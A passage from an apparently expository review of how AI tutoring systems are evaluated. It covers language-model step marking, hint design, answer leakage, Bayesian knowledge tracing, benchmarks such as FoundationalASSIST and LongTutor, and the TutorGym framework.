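The difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone, because a tutor could avoid discouraging students with sound ideas by accepting every line, or avoid approving mistakes by rejecting every line. The difference is about 30 points for GPT-4.1 and o3, 14 to 20 points for the next four models, and almost zero for Llama, which rejected nearly everything that wasn't optimal. DeepSeek has the highest F1 on roundabout steps, but largely because it readily accepted steps of any kind.

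Every condition included the expert's next step, so a model could often recognise an optimal step by checking that the student's step matched the expert's. This makes the near-perfect scores on optimal steps less impressive. When the two steps differed, the model had to work out whether the student's step followed from the premises, and the models struggled to do this.

The design also makes the failures hard to interpret. Each model marked only its own steps, including incorrect ones that it had just chosen as the best available. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably apply it incorrectly and then approve the step, but it might still catch a student's mistake about a different rule. The seven models also marked different sets of steps, so the rows of the table partly reflect what each model got wrong as a student.

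Extra information made little difference. The choice of model explained more than 95 percent of the variance in classification performance, and the feedback condition explained less than 1 percent. Yasir and colleagues think this points to architectural limits. This conclusion seems premature because models with broadly similar architectures differed so much, and all seven are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

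Correct labels didn't guarantee useful feedback either. Two experts rated 100 responses from each condition and gave the lowest scores for identifying the error and giving guidance the student could act on. In one proof, the student knew that "G is false and B is true" was not the case and concluded that G and B were both true, but all that follows is that G is true or B is false. The Peer's feedback began "Great job applying double negation here!" The Judge recommended the right rule but didn't explain why the conclusion was wrong.

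Having one model check another's feedback can help or hurt, depending on how accurate that feedback is. In *When Verification Hurts*, Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) used the same 516 proofs and let the simulated student revise its step after the feedback. A checker helped when the original feedback was less than 70 percent accurate. When it was more than 85 percent accurate, the checker lowered performance by 4 to 6 percentage points because it tended to add too much detail.

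Other tests suggest that incorrect work is harder to judge than correct work. Weitekamp and colleagues found that none of the models they tried beat chance at labelling incorrect actions. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams and found 137 faulty comments on incorrect answers and 30 on correct ones. These are counts, so the difference depends partly on how many answers were incorrect.

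### From a nudge to the next line

A student who knows that 6x + 4 = 18 is wrong may still not know what to write instead. Most tutoring systems then offer a sequence of hints that gradually become more specific. VanLehn describes a common pattern, which for this student might look like this:

| Type of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| Pointing | Look at what the 3 is multiplying. |
| Teaching | A number in front of a bracket multiplies every term inside it. |
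| Bottom-out | Write 6x + 12 = 18. |

The tutor also has to choose which step to hint at. If all of a student's work belongs to one solution, VanLehn recommends hinting at that solution's next step, which here means multiplying out the bracket instead of dividing by 3. This is difficult for a language model that has only the expert's next step. In the logic benchmark, the Teacher and Judge often steered students with valid ideas back to the expert's solution.

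Timing is harder still. A hint that comes too early does the student's thinking for them, and one that comes too late leaves them stuck. Researchers call this the assistance dilemma. DT Tutor, an experimental system that VanLehn describes, treats it as a problem in decision theory. For each action a, such as giving a hint or staying silent, it estimates the probability of each resulting student state s′ and how desirable that state is, U(s′). It then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

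EU(a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | a) × U(s′)

Whether a tutor should give a hint on a line of an equation can depend on how likely the student is to work it out alone. Suppose a student who works out the line alone gains 10 points of utility, one who gets it with a hint gains 4, and one who gives up loses 10. If the student has a 60 percent chance of succeeding alone, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a hint would raise the chance of success to 90 percent, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 - 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, so the tutor should give the hint. For a student with an 80 percent chance of succeeding alone, waiting has an expected utility of 6, so the tutor should wait, since even a hint that always worked would yield only 4.

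The calculation requires a lot of data about students, so most systems use simpler policies. Many wait for the student to click a hint button. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor also steps in after two wrong steps in a row. In contingent tutoring, the tutor chooses its first hint based on how much help the student recently needed. If it starts with hint 2 and the student succeeds only after hint 4, it starts with hint 3 next time. If hint 2 is enough, it starts with hint 1 next time.

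### Students who want the answer, and tutors who give it

Some students use hint buttons to ask for help they don't need, while others guess repeatedly without asking. Students who overuse hints commonly click rapidly through them until the bottom-out hint appears, which is one way of "gaming the system", or getting through the exercise without learning from it. Vincent Aleven's team found in 2006 that 30 percent of students' actions were help requests made too quickly for the students to have read the hints, according to *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren*, LearnLab's page about a program that coaches students in asking for help.

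Designers have tried deducting points for each hint request and delaying the bottom-out hint, which states the next step. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on hints, reports that a coaching program improved students' help-seeking and that the improvement carried over to new material a month later. VanLehn suggests giving the bottom-out hint immediately but requiring the student to explain why the step is correct. Stating the next step isn't necessarily bad teaching if the student still has to think about it.

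A student using a chatbot can often get the answer without clicking through a sequence of hints. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) classified an AI tutor's replies in real student conversations. More than half gave a complete solution, and another 40 percent gave a detailed explanation. Prompts, hints and minimal replies together made up less than 5 percent.

Developers often respond by instructing the model to withhold answers. Students may accept this. In the programming course described in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), they often asked for finished code but generally liked the hints they got instead. However, hints can't help students who don't use the tutor. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that nearly every student tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, but the median student used it in only 17 percent of the sessions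 in which they made errors. This resembles the way some students avoid hint buttons.

Answer leakage occurs when a tutor reveals what the student should be working out, but evaluators differ on what counts as leakage. In the test by Maurya and colleagues, a reply leaked if it revealed the final answer. The rubric used by Yasir and colleagues also penalises a reply for stating the next step or naming the rule. "Write 6x + 12 = 18" would pass the test but fail the rubric. Even a teaching hint, which many tutoring systems give by design, could fail the rubric if it named the rule. Leakage rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable unless the evaluators agree on what students should work out for themselves.

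### How researchers score hints

One way to score a hint is to compare it with an expert's. This is simple, but it penalises a good hint that the expert didn't think of. Another way is to follow the hints and check whether they lead to a correct solution and in how many steps. That works well for algebra or programming, but it rewards a tutor for stating every step outright.

Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, evaluated hints from 18 open models on 1,000 science questions. They used five automatic measures that don't require an expert's hints: how much information a hint adds, how much it repeats, whether it is consistent, how readable it is and how much of the answer it leaks. More informative hints tended to leak more. Some conflict between adding information and withholding the answer is unavoidable. If a student is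 choosing between eight equally likely lines, a hint that rules out four provides one bit of information, and the most informative hint possible provides three bits and leaves only the answer.

Jangra and Muresan then had 41 people answer questions with hints from the best-performing model. In one exchange, a participant had to name the biological kingdom of two organisms and answered "Worms". The participant changed this to "Bacteria" after a hint that worms are not a kingdom, then to "Fungus" after a hint that mentioned athlete's foot and thrush. Participants answered about 22 percent more questions with hints than without, although they rated only about 27 percent of the hints as informative. Some liked hints written in advance because they gave more context, while hints that adapted to participants' answers led them to the solution more efficiently. The automatic measures only partly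 matched participants' opinions, so they are better for filtering out poor hints than for choosing between decent ones.

Hints can also come from automatic methods older than language models. The Hint Factory, which Tithi and colleagues describe, combines past students' solutions into a network of states and actions. It uses the outcomes of those solutions to estimate the most promising action from each state, then suggests that action to later students who reach the same state. Over four semesters of logic proofs, it could provide a correct next-step hint more than 80 percent of the time. It is little help when a student reaches a state that no earlier student reached, which happens often in programming.

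Language models can write a hint for any state, but their hints are less reliable. *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025) evaluated model-written hints for 1,050 states that students had reached in a logic tutor. The hints were 75 percent accurate, and one wrong hint in four is a lot for a student who is already stuck. Human experts rated a sample of the hints highly for clarity and consistency, but less highly for explaining why the suggested step was useful.

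Tithi and colleagues find a similar pattern across the studies they review. Hints from language models can match human hints in surface quality, but often fail to justify the step or guide students toward a better solution. In one programming study, the hints became less helpful as students neared the end of an assignment. Results are better where developers add checks. One team had GPT-4 verify its own explanations, which removed many faulty ones without reducing what students learned. Giving the model failed test cases and corrected programs also improved programming hints.

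### Do models use what they know about the student?

A hint can be accurate, clear and discreet but have nothing to do with the student. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tried to measure this by removing information about the student and checking whether the model's advice changed.

The data were 75 half-minute excerpts from records of ten children using Lynnette, a tutoring system for equations, with a parent beside them. The language model had to suggest messages that the parent could send to the child. Its prompt contained the equation, the conversation so far, the child's correct and incorrect steps, the next step that Lynnette suggested, any hints that Lynnette had displayed, and the knowledge components involved.

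Borchers and Shou made five more versions of each prompt, leaving out one element each time. They gave all six versions to Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o, which produced 1,350 responses (75 scenarios × 6 versions × 3 models). An embedding model then converted each response into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each model and each missing element, the researchers measured the distance between the responses to the full and reduced prompts and averaged it over the 75 scenarios.

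To find out how large an average distance could arise by chance, they pooled the 150 responses, shuffled them, split them into two groups of 75 and measured the average distance between the new pairs. They repeated this 1,000 times. A low p-value means that the real average was unusually large compared with the shuffled averages. The effect size is the difference between the real average and the mean of the shuffled averages, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled averages. The table gives effect sizes, with p-values in brackets.

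| Element removed | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | -1.86 (.997) | 0.19 (.304) | -1.66 (.995) |
| Incorrect steps | -1.21 (.904) | 2.36 (.035) | 0.33 (.293) |
| Suggested next step | -0.75 (.775) | -1.39 (.997) | -1.68 (.999) |
| Hints | -1.97 (.999) | -1.88 (.999) | -2.16 (.999) |
| Knowledge components | -2.00 (.998) | -1.37 (.994) | -1.90 (.998) |

Only one of the 15 results is significant at the .05 level: Llama3-70B's responses changed when the prompt left out the child's mistakes. Borchers and Shou conclude that most models adapted very little and are unlikely to match the learning benefits of tutoring systems. The test provides only weak evidence for both the positive finding and the negative ones.

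The positive finding is fragile because the researchers ran 15 tests and report no correction for multiple testing. If the tests were independent and no element had any effect, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be 1 - 0.95^15, or about 54 percent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .0033. The finding's p-value of .035 is more than ten times as large.

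The shuffling creates a deeper problem for the negative findings. A real pair consists of two responses to the same scenario, with the same equation and the same child. After shuffling, a response has only a 1 in 149 chance of being paired with its original partner, so nearly every shuffled pair combines advice about two different situations. In effect, Borchers and Shou tested whether removing one element changes a response more than replacing the whole scenario does.

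For example, suppose that two responses to the same prompt differ by 0.05 on average, that removing the hints raises this to 0.20, and that responses to different scenarios differ by 0.40. The model is clearly using the hints, since removing them quadruples the distance. But the shuffled average will be close to 0.40, far above the real average of 0.20, so the p-value will be close to 1.

In a well-calibrated test of an element with no effect, about one p-value in a hundred would exceed .99, but ten of the 15 published p-values do. The test appears biased toward high p-values, so those ten results can't show that the models ignored the missing information. The same bias makes a false positive less likely than the 54 percent figure suggests, so the result for Llama3-70B may be real. It is also plausible, since a tutor who doesn't know about a mistake can't correct it. But one result from a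 badly calibrated test is weak evidence.

This design has problems that even a perfect statistical test wouldn't fix. Some scenarios lacked hints or mistakes, and removing an empty list changes nothing. Other elements are redundant, since a competent tutor can work out the next step and the skill it requires from the equation, so its advice shouldn't change much when those labels are removed. A small change in wording can also matter a great deal to a student. "Add 2" and "subtract 2" might have similar embeddings, but only "add 2" is right for 4x - 2 = 6.

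A fairer test would collect two responses to each full prompt and one to each reduced prompt. The researchers could then check, within each scenario, whether the reduced-prompt response is further from one of the full-prompt responses than the two full-prompt responses are from each other. If the missing element made no difference, either distance would be equally likely to be larger. This would take only 225 more responses, one for each combination of scenario and model.

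Borchers and Shou also rated the quality of the advice with a program trained to recognise good tutoring. The program classified 68 percent of Llama3-8B's responses to errors as good tutoring, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o and 47 percent for Llama3-70B. The margins of error are 11 to 14 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The result is also odd because Llama3-8B sometimes produced gibberish and gave the required three suggestions only 35 percent of the time. One of its typical suggestions was "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x." This is good tutoring practice, but it would suit almost any student and equation, so evaluators need to measure quality and responsiveness separately.

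All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones. Adak and colleagues found little evidence in general on whether AI tutors adapt their help to the individual learner. *MUSE* (2026) tests this more directly, using programming problems with several valid solutions to check whether a tutor supports the one a student is already pursuing. Three models became 12 to 20 percentage points more likely to support a correct idea when the tutor began by asking about the student's approach. Asking didn't reliably help when the student's reasoning was wrong. Additional training made the models more responsive, but giving them a list of possible solutions during that training did not consistently improve them further.

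### Two students with the same answer

Suppose two students solve 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 with a tutoring system, and both finish with x = 1. The first writes 6x + 4 = 18, gets a pointing hint, corrects the line and does the rest alone. The second clicks through to the bottom-out hint on all four lines and copies it each time. A final-answer scorer would give both students full marks. Counting errors would be worse, because it would favor the second student, who made none while copying. The evaluator has to look at the steps and hints together to see that the first student did most of the work and the second did almost none.

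An evaluator can use the same records to distinguish two tutors whose sessions both end with the right answer on the screen. One tutor might approve 6x + 4 = 18, let the student arrive at x = 7/3 and then reveal that the answer is 1. Another might catch the error at once and get the student moving again with a single question. From the step-by-step records, the evaluator can count the wrong lines each tutor approved and the sound lines it rejected, check whether its hints followed the student's plan, and see how much it had to reveal before the student could continue. These measures describe the help a student received and don't establish that the student learned from it. The evaluator can next check whether the student needs less help with the next bracket, as they should if the pointing hint worked.

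## Mastery tracking

To tell whether the pointing hint worked, an evaluator has to follow one knowledge component from problem to problem and see whether the student handles it better each time. Tutoring systems already do this in their student models, and researchers call it mastery tracking or knowledge tracing. The best-known method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the 1990s, when its inventors built it into a tutor that taught students to write short programs.

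### How the estimate works

Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a component or doesn't. The tutor can't observe this directly, and one mark doesn't settle it, because students who know a skill sometimes slip and students who don't know it sometimes guess right. The method needs four probabilities for each component:

| Quantity | Probability that | Example |
|---|---|---|
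| Initial knowledge, p | the student knows the component before practising it | 0.3 |
| Learning, T | a student who doesn't know it learns it during one step | 0.1 |
| Slip, S | a student who knows it still gets the step wrong | 0.1 |
| Guess, G | a student who doesn't know it still gets the step right | 0.2 |

Each mark leads to two calculations. The first uses Bayes' rule to revise p in the light of the mark:

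After a correct step: p′ = p(1 - S) / [p(1 - S) + (1 - p)G]

After a wrong step: p′ = pS / [pS + (1 - p)(1 - G)]

The second allows for the chance that the student learned the component during the step:

New p = p′ + (1 - p′)T

Suppose 100 students try to multiply out a bracket for the first time, and 30 of them know how. Of those 30, 27 write a correct line and 3 slip. Of the other 70, 14 guess right. Students who know the skill wrote 27 of the 41 correct lines, so a correct line raises the estimated probability that a student knows it from 0.30 to 27/41, or 0.66. Adding a 10% chance that a student who didn't know the skill learned it on this attempt brings the estimate to 0.69.

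| Mark | Estimate before | After weighing the mark | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Correct | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correct | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

*Going Online* (Zhang and Maclellan, 2021) follows the usual rule of counting a skill as mastered once the estimate reaches 0.95. This student reaches that threshold on the third bracket, so the tutor can move on to something else.

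When the mastery estimate p for brackets is 0.98, the student's predicted chance of getting the next step right is p(1 - S) + (1 - p)G, which here is about 0.89 rather than 0.98. It can never exceed 0.9 because the slip rate S is 0.1.

In its usual form, the model assumes that students never forget what they have learned. It also assumes a 10 percent chance of learning at every step, so even an endless run of mistakes would leave this estimate at about 0.11. Some parameter values make no sense. If S were 0.6 and G were 0.5, a correct answer would lower the estimate, because students who didn't know the skill would be more likely to answer correctly than those who did. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* analyses the equations to find a range of values for which the model behaves as intended.

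### What a wrong mark does to later decisions

The equations assume that every mark is correct. Suppose a student's first attempt at expanding a bracket gives the familiar mistake 6x + 4 = 18. Marking it wrong lowers the mastery estimate from 0.30 to about 0.15, but if a language model marks the line as correct, the estimate rises to 0.69.

The student then gets the next two brackets right. With accurate marking, the estimate is now 0.83 and the tutor sets another bracket, but with the false approval it is 0.98 and the tutor stops. One more correct line would have raised the accurate estimate to 0.96, so a single marking error makes this student miss only one problem.

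A grader that is often too lenient does much more damage. A student who can't multiply out brackets, and learns nothing along the way, has a 0.8 percent chance of guessing right three times in a row. Yasir and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 accepted 29 percent of incorrect steps in logic proofs. A grader that accepted the same share of incorrect lines with brackets would mark 43 percent of this student's lines correct, and the chance of three in a row would rise to 8 percent. At the 71 percent they measured for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the chance would be 45 percent, so nearly half of such students would leave the topic after three lines.

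A designer who knows how lenient the grader is can compensate by raising the guess value. With G at 0.43 instead of 0.2, the estimate passes 0.95 after five correct marks in a row instead of three. This makes the tutor safer, but competent students do extra work because the grader is unreliable. Wrong rejections also waste students' time. A tutor model that wrongly rejects 6x + 12 - 2 = 16 would lower the estimate to 0.15 for a student who has just shown the skill.

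### Learning curves

A learning curve plots the error rate on a knowledge component against the number of opportunities to practise it. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, whose theory of skill learning shaped many tutoring systems, assume that knowledge gains strength with practice, so people keep getting faster and making fewer errors after they first grasp a skill. The curve should therefore fall steeply at first and then more gently.

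The power law of practice is the classic description of this shape. If E(1) is the error rate at the first opportunity and b is the rate of improvement, the error rate at opportunity n is

E(n) = E(1) × n^(-b)

If the error rate is 40 percent at the first opportunity and b = 0.5, it falls to 20 percent at the fourth opportunity and 10 percent at the sixteenth. Each halving takes four times as many total opportunities. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so departures from it are easy to spot.

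Bayesian knowledge tracing predicts a slightly different curve. With the example values, the average error rate starts at 59 percent, drops to 29 percent by the tenth opportunity and levels off at 10 percent, the slip rate. The average curve is smooth even though each student in the model switches from not knowing to knowing in a single step, so a smooth average is poor evidence that individual students improve gradually.

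Zhang and Maclellan analysed their data with the Additive Factors Model, a common alternative that calculates the odds of a correct step from the student's ability, the difficulty of the skill and the amount of practice so far. Under this model, errors eventually disappear, but real students keep making some. Adding a slip term for each skill reduced the average prediction error from 0.257 to 0.240.

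A learning curve can also turn upward at its right-hand end even if nobody is getting worse. Students who reach mastery stop practising, so the last points come from a shrinking group who found the skill hard.

An evaluator can compare the learning curves of students who worked with two different tutors if the students and problems were similar. Weitekamp and colleagues also draw learning curves for AI agents acting as students.

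### When the list of components is wrong

Mastery estimates and learning curves both depend on sorting steps into the right knowledge components. For example, a designer might treat both divisions in solving 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 as one component, even though a student might be able to divide 2x = 2 by 2 but not 3(2x + 4) = 18 by 3.

On equations like this one, the student's marks for the component alternate between wrong and right. Over three equations, the estimate goes 0.15, 0.49, 0.20, 0.57, 0.23, 0.61. It never approaches 0.95, so the tutor keeps assigning both kinds of division and can't identify which one is causing the trouble. The learning curve zigzags instead of falling. If the student instead gets a page of equations without brackets, three correct divisions bring the estimate to 0.98, and the tutor treats division with brackets as mastered even though it has no record of the student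 attempting it.

Splitting the component in two fixes this example, but a designer can also split components too finely. If every equation had its own division skill, each skill would have only one data point, too few to draw a curve. The tutor also couldn't use a student's success on one equation to predict how they would do on the next.

The tutor's calculations show few signs of any of this. Adak and colleagues point out that a wrong or overly coarse list produces mastery estimates that are consistent with one another but educationally wrong, so they think evaluators must also validate the choice of components. Their advice is timely because developers have begun to use language models to write the lists or to label each turn of a conversation with a component. A jagged curve can indicate a problem with a list, as can worse predictions of students' next steps than another list produces.

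### From marking replies to following students

Mastery tracking lets an evaluator measure how a student changes over several problems instead of the quality of one answer or reply. It also distinguishes the two students who both reached x = 1, one with a single pointing hint and the other by copying four bottom-out hints. Analysts commonly count only the first attempt at each step and mark a step with a hint as wrong, so the first student gets one wrong mark and three right ones, and the second gets four wrong marks. If the first student handles the next bracket correctly without a hint, the estimate of their mastery of that skill goes up.

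This rule is harsh, since a student may learn a lot from a hint. But the model allows for learning after a wrong step, and the next unassisted attempt shows whether the student learned.

The evaluator can also test whether the tutor uses its own estimate, for example by keeping the current equation the same and changing the student's history. If the tutor estimates the student's bracket skills at 0.15, it should probably choose more bracket practice or a fuller explanation, while at 0.98 it should move on or say less. The responses have to differ in this direction, because a model that samples its words at random will rarely give the same response twice, even with the same history.

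Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should separately test the link between a tutor's model of the learner and its later actions. Only 20 of the 88 studies they examined had a tutor that explicitly modelled the learner's state, and 14 of those used the model to choose a later action. Nine combined such a model, an action that depended on it, an explicit teaching policy and a later result for the learner or the task. Adapting to the learner can be valuable, as in one five-month school trial where an adaptive order of practice led to better exam results than a fixed order.

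### Predicting a real student's next answer

A language model that tutors without separate knowledge-tracing software has to infer what a student knows from the student's history. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Its dataset, FoundationalASSIST, has 1.7 million responses by 5,000 students to 3,395 mathematics problems, mostly for grades 6 to 8. It includes the text of each problem and the student's actual answer, whereas older tracing datasets usually contain only problem numbers and whether each answer was right.

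A wrong answer can show what mistake a student made. In one problem, a batch of spice mix needs ¾ cup of chili powder, and the student has to say how many batches 9 cups will make. A student who writes 27 instead of 12 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the denominator.

For each of 500 students, the models received everything the student had done so far, which was at least 50 problems, and a new problem with its correct answer. They had to predict whether the student would get it right and exactly what the student would write. Each of the four open-weight models made about 27,700 predictions. The table gives the percentage that were accurate.

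| Model | Right or wrong | Exact answer | Exact answer, when the student's was incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2 | 41.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 55.8 | 38.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 54.0 | 35.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.3 | 44.3 | 3.7 |

Always predicting success would have been right 51.3 percent of the time. The best model, using dozens or hundreds of earlier answers, was right about five percentage points more often. On this task, the models did about as well with 50 past problems as with 400.

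The exact-answer scores are less impressive than they look because the models were given the correct answer. Worden and colleagues see real ability in the 39 to 50 percent accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions, where a random guess would almost never be right. But a program that always copied the correct answer would match nearly every student who succeeded and score about 51 percent overall, higher than any of the four models. The last column is a much better test, and it shows that the models rarely anticipated the student's mistake.

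Llama 3.3 comes close to this copying strategy. It correctly predicted 85.4 percent of students' successes but only 12.6 percent of their failures. (These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 50 percent, not 52.3, so the published numbers are slightly inconsistent.) A tutor with this bias would miss most of the students who were about to need help.

It is unclear whether the histories contained information that any decent tracing method could have used. The researchers took the first problem that the student got right and the first that the student got wrong from each run of ten. This balances the sample, but it also removes most of the benefit of knowing whether a student is generally strong or weak, since both kinds of student contribute about one success and one failure per run. The models had to predict which particular problems a student would fail. Worden and colleagues do not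 report how Bayesian knowledge tracing or a trained neural network does on the same sample, so we can't tell how much better a good method would do. They also gave the models no examples or extra training, and stronger models now exist.

A good problem for checking mastery is one that students who have the skill usually get right and students who lack it usually get wrong. Test designers call this property discrimination. In another test by Worden and colleagues, four models had to choose which of two problems discriminated better. All four scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, with results from 31 to 47 percent. GPT-OSS-120B was right on only 24 percent of the pairs with larger differences in discrimination, which suggests systematic confusion more than a lack of information. The researchers suspect that the models treat harder problems as more discriminating, although a problem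 that nearly everyone fails separates students poorly. The models were better at judging difficulty itself, picking the harder of two problems 64 to 69 percent of the time.

### Finding evidence, diagnosing and teaching

A tutor with a long record of a student's work can miss the relevant attempts, misinterpret them, or teach badly even after a correct diagnosis. LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark, gives the model a student's past attempts and a separate current question. It scores three tasks individually: answering factual questions about the history, diagnosing the student's difficulty, and writing a teaching response.

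In *RegulaTutor*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several recent models on 1,000 human-annotated LongTutor cases, each with a history of 199 records. Accuracy is in percent, and another language model scored the teaching from 1 to 5.

| Model | Finding evidence | Diagnosis | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4 | 45.5 | 3.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.4 | 29.3 | 3.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 37.7 | 3.56 |
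| Kimi K3 | 47.2 | 25.8 | 3.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5 | 48.2 | 3.11 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20.0 | 29.7 | 2.63 |

These models are much newer than the ones Worden and colleagues tested, but none diagnosed even half of the cases correctly. Being good at finding evidence doesn't seem to make a model good at diagnosis. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the worst of the five larger models at finding evidence but the best at diagnosis, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was nearly the reverse.

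RegulaTutor is software that surrounds a model, retrieves records from the history and turns them into teaching instructions. Its rules are simpler than Bayesian knowledge tracing. Two errors on a concept count as repeated difficulty, and two correct answers out of two count as earlier success. With the example values above, Bayesian knowledge tracing gives an estimate of 0.92 after two correct steps, just short of mastery. The software raised the small Qwen model's diagnosis score from 29.7 to 50.8. For the five larger models, the average gains were only about three points in evidence and in diagnosis.

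With RegulaTutor, Gemini's evidence score rose from 57.4 to 75.6 and its teaching score from 3.41 to 3.92, but its diagnosis score fell from 45.5 to 37.6. When DeepSeek V4 Pro ran inside DeepTutor, a rival system, its teaching score also rose, from 3.11 to 3.89, one of the highest in the study, while its diagnosis score fell by ten points. Evidently, a response can get a high teaching score even when the model has misdiagnosed the student. The judge may be rewarding replies that mention a student's past work, whether or not the model interprets that work correctly.

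In separate runs, Li and colleagues froze the teaching policy so that it no longer changed with the student's history, and the teaching score fell from 3.34 to 3.20. This is some evidence that the history influenced the teaching, but the effect is small, and the judge saw only the responses, not what a student did with them. LongTutor is a static benchmark, despite its long histories, because no student learns or forgets in response to the model.

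### Predicting well and choosing well

Researchers usually evaluate tracing methods in a similarly static way. They take records of students who have finished practising, hide each answer in turn and measure how well a method predicts it. But a tutor uses the method to decide what the student does next, and those decisions determine which answers will be available to learn from.

Zhang and Maclellan compared several methods on the practical task of deciding when a student has practised enough. They tested each method on 30 simulated students, programs that learn fraction arithmetic from examples and feedback. After each problem, the tutor picked another at random from those that involved at least one unmastered skill. The table shows roughly how many problems of each type a simulated student received.

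| Method | Add, different denominators | Add, same denominator | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracing, all problems assigned | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Three correct in a row | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Bayesian tracing, hand-set values | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Bayesian tracing, values from human data | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 78 | under 3 | under 3 |

Deep knowledge tracing uses a neural network that takes the whole sequence of a student's steps as input. It often predicts recorded answers better than Bayesian knowledge tracing, but here it assigned almost every problem of one type and hardly any of the others.

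The network's predictions were correct, but the tutor used them at the wrong time. Between problems, it treated the predicted chance of success on each skill as a measure of mastery, but some skills can't be used at the start of a problem. In our equation, a student who begins by writing x = 1 as the result of "divide both sides by 2" has made an invalid move, even if they are good at division. The network had learned that such attempts fail, so it predicted a success rate near zero, which the tutor treated as a lack of mastery. Earlier tests didn't reveal the problem because they used one-step exercises.

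A designer could probably fix this fault by asking for each prediction at the step where the skill applies, but a score for predicting recorded answers would not have exposed it. The simulation also revealed a bug in the researchers' Bayesian tracing code that their previous work had missed.

Their comparison of the methods' efficiency is less convincing. They divided the predicted success rate after practice by the number of practice opportunities, so a method can score well by stopping too soon. Deep knowledge tracing got the best scores of all on the two problem types it had almost skipped. Bayesian tracing also stopped early on some skills. On one of them, the predicted success rate was 73 percent, although frequent slips limited how high it could go. The simple rule of three correct answers in a row gave a little more practice and worked reasonably well.

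Even with the same tracing method, practice can be chosen well or badly. In *Simulating Learners’ Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026), Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues simulated tutoring systems in which the learner picks a skill and the system supplies a problem that uses it. They based the simulations on data from 261 students in two areas, solving equations and interpreting graphs, and ran 1,000 simulated learners through each set-up. Every set-up tracked mastery using Bayesian knowledge tracing with a 0.95 threshold, but the rule learners used to pick their next skill varied.

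Overpractice is the number of times learners practised a skill they had already mastered. Seven of the eight rules for choosing a skill, including picking the weakest and picking at random, averaged 1.7 extra practices in equations and 3.2 in graphs. Under the eighth, cautious learners chose the skill whose estimate would fall least if they did badly, which led to about 30 extra practices in equations and 29 in graphs.

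Noh and colleagues suggest that these learners kept returning to skills they were already good at. The equations make this plausible. With the example values, one mistake lowers an estimate of 0.69 to 0.30 but an estimate of 0.98 only to 0.89. The explanation may be incomplete, because a mistake also barely lowers an estimate that is already near its minimum.

Limiting the cautious learners to unmastered skills close to the threshold cut overpractice to 1.8 in equations and 3.2 in graphs. The same limit hardly affected the learners who were already choosing well. Giving cautious learners harder problems cut overpractice to 2.0 in equations but did little in graphs.

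The study doesn't compare tracing methods, and its simulated learners never change their strategy, as a bored student might. It also uses the tracing model to determine when a skill has been mastered. If the model marks a skill as mastered too early, as Zhang and Maclellan found it sometimes did, the study counts some practice that students needed as overpractice.

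## Running an agent inside a working tutoring system

Zhang and Maclellan found the fault in deep knowledge tracing because they let the method make decisions inside a running tutor. TutorGym lets researchers do the same with other agents, including language models. Weitekamp and colleagues built it as a standard interface between AI agents and tutoring systems already tested in classrooms. They modelled it on OpenAI's Gym, which lets researchers run the same agent in many environments, such as Atari games.

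An agent can act as either the student or the tutor. As the student, it fills in boxes and the tutoring system marks them. As the tutor, it does the tutor model's job, and the researchers compare its decisions with the original tutor model's.

### Three families of tutors

TutorGym connects to three families of tutoring systems. A domain here is one type of problem, such as adding fractions.

| | CTAT | Apprentice Tutors | OATutor |
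|---|---|---|---|
| Typical problem | Several steps, often in flexible order | Several steps in a fixed order | One step |
| Domains tested | 10 | 30 | 183 |
| Problems available | 732 | Generated at random | 5,161 |
| Student records in the tests | None | About 15,000 actions | None |

Tutors built with the Cognitive Tutor Authoring Tools (CTAT) are the oldest and most flexible of these. They check steps using behaviour graphs, in which a single state sometimes has dozens of correct next actions. Their interfaces include number lines and draggable objects as well as text boxes.

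Apprentice Tutors use rules that divide a task into subtasks. They can use algebra software to recognise that 12 + 6x = 18 is the same as 6x + 12 = 18. The rules could in principle support many solution paths, but the tutors in TutorGym follow a fixed sequence, with one or two correct actions at a time. The scaffold level setting controls how finely the tutor divides that sequence. For this equation, one level might give the student four boxes and another only a box for the answer. Colleges still use these tutors. AI ALOE's *Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from a US research institute for adult learning, mentions an early pilot at Southeastern Technical College where the tutors helped students with drug calculations.

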